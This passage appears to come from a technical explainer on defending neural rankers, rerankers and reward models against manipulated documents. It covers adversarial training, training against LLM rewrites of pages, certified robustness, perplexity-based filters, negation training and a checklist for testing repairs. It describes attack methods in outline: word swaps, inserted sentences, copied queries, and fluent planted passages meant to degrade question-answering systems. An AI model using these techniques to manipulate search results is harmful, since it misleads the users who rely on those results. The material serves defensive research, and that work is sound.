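Tamber and colleagues tested this in February 2026. They trained three kinds of model that score text: a retriever, a reranker and a reward model, which grades a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. They trained each model separately against several kinds of edit, then tested it on all of them.

For most edits they used a one-sided penalty,

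$$\left[\max\left(0,\;s(q,d')-s(q,d)\right)\right]^2,$$

where *d*′ is the edited version of *d*. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25, while a fall to 1.5 costs nothing. This seems safer than PIAT's penalty for a ranker that must also respond to negation, because it leaves the ranker free to lower a document's score after someone inserts "not". It could still discourage a justified rise.

The training methods differ in the edits they use. The simplest scrambles characters and words. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds small amounts of noise to the token vectors, in the direction that most increases the ranker's loss. Injection training inserts unrelated sentences or copies the query into irrelevant passages. Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase.

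The table shows results for the reranker, which is based on Qwen3-0.6B. The first three columns of figures give the average number of search steps needed to lift an irrelevant passage to first place, counting failed searches as 512 steps, so higher is better. Lower is better in the two insertion columns.

| Training | Scrambled text | HotFlip swaps | Fluent word swaps | Unrelated sentence raises score | Copied query ranks first | Average nDCG@10 |
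|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Scrambled text | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrase | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

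Training a ranker against one way of changing words also helps protect it against others. For example, training on scrambled text makes HotFlip searches take 106 steps instead of 62. Training against changed words gives little protection against inserted text, and vice versa. Injection training almost eliminates the response to unrelated sentences, but searches for word changes then succeed slightly faster than before. The reward model was an exception, since injection training also made it noticeably harder to attack with changed words.

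Paraphrase training helped all three models very little. An operator who trains a ranker to tolerate ordinary rewording shouldn't expect it to withstand a deliberate search for wording that changes its rankings.

Combined training, which leaves out paraphrases, gave the broadest protection. Average ranking quality also rose slightly, from 61.5 to 62.4, so here too robustness didn't reduce accuracy. Training took about 40 hours on four H100 processors, for a reranker that is small by current standards. It made attacks harder, but with enough steps, searches still succeeded against the combined model for 81% to 95% of passages, depending on the kind of edit.

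Among three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the success rate of inserted sentences increased with size, so a bigger model can't be relied on to make a ranker more robust.

### Training against whole rewrites

Word swaps are a poor approximation of the changes a language model makes when an author asks it to rewrite a page. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, built a defence against such rewrites for search engines that write an answer from a few selected pages. The rewrites keep the original's facts but add statistics, citations, an authoritative tone and other features that make a language model more likely to use the page.

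They kept a Qwen3 reranker's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones. For each training query, the reranker should prefer the original page to its rewrite, and should also prefer another relevant page to the rewrite. If Δ(*d*) is the change in a document's score caused by the new weights, the loss for a preferred document *d<sub>w</sub>* and a rewrite *d<sub>l</sub>* amounts to

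$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[\Delta(d_w)-\Delta(d_l)]}},$$

where β sets the strength of the preference. A further term keeps Δ similar for the original and the other relevant page, so that their order relative to each other stays roughly as it was.

Training the new reranker took only 36 cases. It reduced the share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the rewritten page as a source from 45.5% without a defence to 10.1%. GPT-5.5's use of ordinary pages rose from 90% to 99% of its level when the list contained no rewrite. Four of the seven rewriting methods in the test were absent from training, so this is better evidence of general protection than PIAT's result. However, the 616 test cases come from only 88 queries, each with all seven rewrites.

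The training treats every rewrite as worse than its original, so this reranker might lower a page that a publisher improved by adding a statistic and a citation, such as the toxic dose of xylitol and a source for it. The 99% figure doesn't rule that out, because it measures pages that nobody had rewritten for the test. Blind relevance grades for each original and its rewrite would show how many of the lowered pages should have been lowered.

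### Proving that an edit cannot work

Training does not guarantee robustness to edits that the search missed. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CertDR, a method that can sometimes prove that synonym substitutions from a fixed list cannot lift a document from below position *K* into the top *K*.

CertDR replaces the ranker's score with an average over randomly altered copies of the document:

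$$\bar s(q,d)=\mathbb{E}\left[s(q,R)\right].$$

CertDR makes each copy *R* by replacing every word with one drawn at random from that word's list of near neighbours, which includes the word itself. The score *s* must lie between 0 and 1.

The proof depends on overlap. If an author changes "toxic" to "poisonous", the two words have mostly the same neighbours, so the original and the edited document produce mostly the same random copies. Only the copies that they don't share can change the average. For each word *w*, let *h<sub>w</sub>* be the share of its list that also appears in the list of its least similar synonym. Then no substitution can raise the document's average score by more than

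$$B_d=1-\prod_w h_w.$$

The top *K* is safe if the gap between positions *K* and *K* + 1 is larger than this bound for every document below:

$$\bar s(q,d_K)-\bar s(q,d_{K+1})>\max_d B_d.$$

If a passage has ten words with synonyms, each with an overlap of 0.99, the bound is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 0.10. If all 58 words of an average MS MARCO passage have synonyms, the bound grows to 0.44, and the scores of neighbouring documents seldom differ by 44% of the whole scale.

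This helps explain why the method certifies so few queries. With a BERT ranker, Wu and colleagues certified the first result for 15.5% of 200 queries on long documents and 14.0% on passages. They certified the top ten results for 3.0% of queries on long documents and 9.5% on passages.

Averaging also makes the ranking worse. On long documents, MRR@10 fell from 0.443 to 0.226, because the altered copies look unlike the text the ranker was trained on. Training the ranker on altered copies raised MRR@10 to 0.364, still 18% lower than before averaging. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 random copies to estimate an average score for certification, so an engine that ranked every candidate this way would need about 1,000 times as much computation.

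They also ran PRADA against the defended ranker and found that 40.0% of edited documents rose, compared with 57.0% under data augmentation. The comparison favours CertDR, because its figure counts only queries that it had certified. At 3.0% of 200, that is about six queries, all with an unusually large gap below the tenth result. (Documents can still rise on a certified query, as long as they stay outside the top ten.)

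Several common edits fall outside the proof:

- It covers replaced words, so an inserted sentence or a copied query can still succeed.
- It assumes that the query stays the same.
- It doesn't protect the order within the top *K*, so an author in fifth place could still reach first.
- Because the averages are estimates, each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

The list of synonyms needs checking too. CertDR selects synonyms using GloVe, a set of ordinary word vectors, so the list can include opposites. If "harmless" is listed as a synonym for "toxic", the certificate guarantees that swapping them can't lift a page into the top *K*, even when the swap turns a wrong answer to the query into the right one.

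### Filtering out suspicious text

Another approach leaves the ranker unchanged and removes manipulated documents before it scores them. A common filter uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Clumsy word swaps tend to raise perplexity, and the filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a cut-off.

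Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, tested such filters on about 10,000 manipulated passages and their originals. The two groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The perplexity filter was right 74.5% of the time for PRADA's word swaps, but only 50.8% for IDEM, which has a language model write a sentence connecting the passage to the query.

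In a ranked list, the perplexity filter did more harm than the attack. Up to three manipulated passages per query lowered MRR@10 from 0.392 to 0.360, and filtering lowered it further, to 0.273. Most candidates are ordinary passages, and the filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of these, including many relevant ones. The cut-off that gave the best ranking was so high that the filter removed almost nothing.

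A classifier trained on all three kinds of manipulation did much better, restoring MRR@10 to 0.385. One trained only on PRADA's edits recognised 99.8% of them but did no better than guessing on the other two kinds. Adding the query to the classifier's input made it more accurate on individual passages but made the ranking worse, because the classifier learned to treat relevance as a sign of manipulation.

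Fluent text is even harder to detect. *MIRAGE* (2025) found that perplexity easily caught nonsense produced by gradient searches, but couldn't separate the paper's own fluent planted documents from ordinary ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested passages written to make a question-answering system give vague, useless answers. It reports the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen harmful passage has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a filter no better than chance scores 0.5.

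| Collection | AUC |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 0.197 |

On Natural Questions, perplexity was barely better than chance at identifying the harmful passage. On FiQA, the harmful passage was more fluent than the human-written one about four times in five, so a filter that rejects surprising text would mainly remove human writing. Rejecting the more fluent text instead would work on FiQA but fail on HotpotQA. In Li and colleagues' study of rewritten pages, a perplexity filter reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page only from 50.3% to 50.0%, averaged over five language models.

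*SCI-Defense* (2026) improves the measure by computing perplexity in windows of ten tokens and using the worst window. For example, a 200-token page might contain a ten-token string of gibberish with an average surprise of 8 per token, against 3 for the rest. The page average is only 3.25, but the worst window reaches 8. Windows help detect short strings of nonsense but not fluent rewriting. To detect rewriting, *SCI-Defense* compares each candidate with the others for the same query and looks for an unusual density of query words and specifications, though this might also flag a page that answers the query unusually well.

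### Teaching the ranker to notice a "not"

The repairs so far aim to make a ranker less sensitive to changes in a document, but a ranker that ignores negation needs to become more sensitive to it. The obvious training data are pairs of passages that differ in a negation, with a query for each passage that only that passage answers. NevIR contains such pairs, and monoT5-base's improvement after training on them remains the best evidence that this kind of repair works.

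A simple loss for one pair adds up the penalties for both queries:

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-m_1}\right)+\log\left(1+e^{-m_2}\right),$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the lead of the correct passage under the first query and *m*<sub>2</sub> is its lead under the second. In the example about nickel coins, the correct passage led by 0.3 under one query and trailed by 0.2 under the other, so the loss is 0.55 + 0.80 = 1.35. Removing the ranker's general preference for one of the passages would make both leads 0.05, and the loss would still be 1.34. Only a stronger response to the negation can bring it close to zero.

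Training on these pairs can damage ordinary ranking. Mixing in ordinary training examples should reduce the damage, but the engineer has to find the right proportion by experiment. The gain may also be narrow. Learning to handle negation in passages seldom helped with exclusions in queries, so numbers, dates and names probably need their own pairs.

### Keeping other signals beside the neural score

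A search engine can also limit the damage by making the neural score one signal among several. Google does this, partly so that its engineers can trace faults. In the earlier example of documents A and B, the neural score had a weight of 0.3, so a rise of 1.5 in A's neural score added only 0.45 to its final score.

Swapping a word in a document doesn't change its links or clicks, but it can change its keyword signals. Liu and colleagues ran BM25 on passages edited to fool BERT, and 56.4% of them rose, compared with 92.1% under BERT. BM25's MRR@10 fell by 13%, compared with 16% for BERT. All nine edited passages were ranked in one list, so some may have risen only because others lost a query word. Even so, BM25 offered little protection, and it was only half as accurate as BERT before the edits.

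Blending with a low weight on the neural score limits the effect of the neural ranker's mistakes, but it also weakens the responses that an operator wants. If the neural score correctly falls by 1.5 after someone inserts "not", the final score with the same weight falls by only 0.45, and the other signals are unlikely to make up the difference.

### Testing the repaired ranker

A repair may teach the ranker only the examples in the test that exposed the fault, so rerunning that test isn't enough. A fuller check has five parts.

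1. **Recalculate the threshold δ.** Training can shrink all of a ranker's scores. If every score is halved, every shift is halved too, and the ranker seems twice as stable although no document has changed places. The median gap between neighbouring results has to come from the repaired ranker.

2. **Use fresh edits.** The test should share no queries or documents with the training data, and it should include at least one kind of edit that training left out. For a ranker trained on synonyms, that means inserted sentences and copied queries. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that this is where a narrow repair will fail.

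3. **Search again, with knowledge of the defence.** Edits that fooled the old ranker may fail on the new one while other edits work just as well. The search should therefore run on the repaired ranker, with its gradients if possible. If the defence includes a perplexity filter, the search should keep only edits that pass it, and if the ranker averages over random copies, the search should aim at the average. The old and new rankers need the same generous number of attempts, and the report should give the number of steps to success as well as the success rate.

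4. **Measure accuracy on unedited documents.** Data augmentation cost Liu and colleagues' ranker 0.013 in MRR@10, a loss that would be easy to miss on the 43 queries of the 2019 TREC set. The thousands of MS MARCO development questions are a better choice. For a filter, the tester should also count the relevant documents it removes and check who wrote them, because a filter for odd language may mostly catch people writing in a second language.

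5. **Repeat the tests that change meaning.** A ranker can become insensitive to synonyms by becoming insensitive to single words in general, including "not". The main results for PIAT, CertDR and Tamber and colleagues' training methods contain no test of negation, so nobody can tell from them whether this happened.

Invented figures for two repairs of the same ranker show why the last part matters:

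| Measure | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases that move the score by more than δ | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| nDCG@10 on unedited documents | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| NevIR pairs ordered correctly for both queries | 50% | 49% | 15% |

Repair A removed most of the unwanted response to paraphrases and kept the response to negation. Repair B looks slightly better in the earlier rows, but its 15% in the last row is below the 25% that random ordering would achieve, so for most pairs the ranker now puts the same passage first whichever query it receives.

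If the neural ranker is only one of several ranking signals, the operator should then compare the final results pages before and after the repair. Retraining can change the scale of the neural score. If the weight *w* stays the same, this changes the score's influence on every query, including queries where no one has edited a document.
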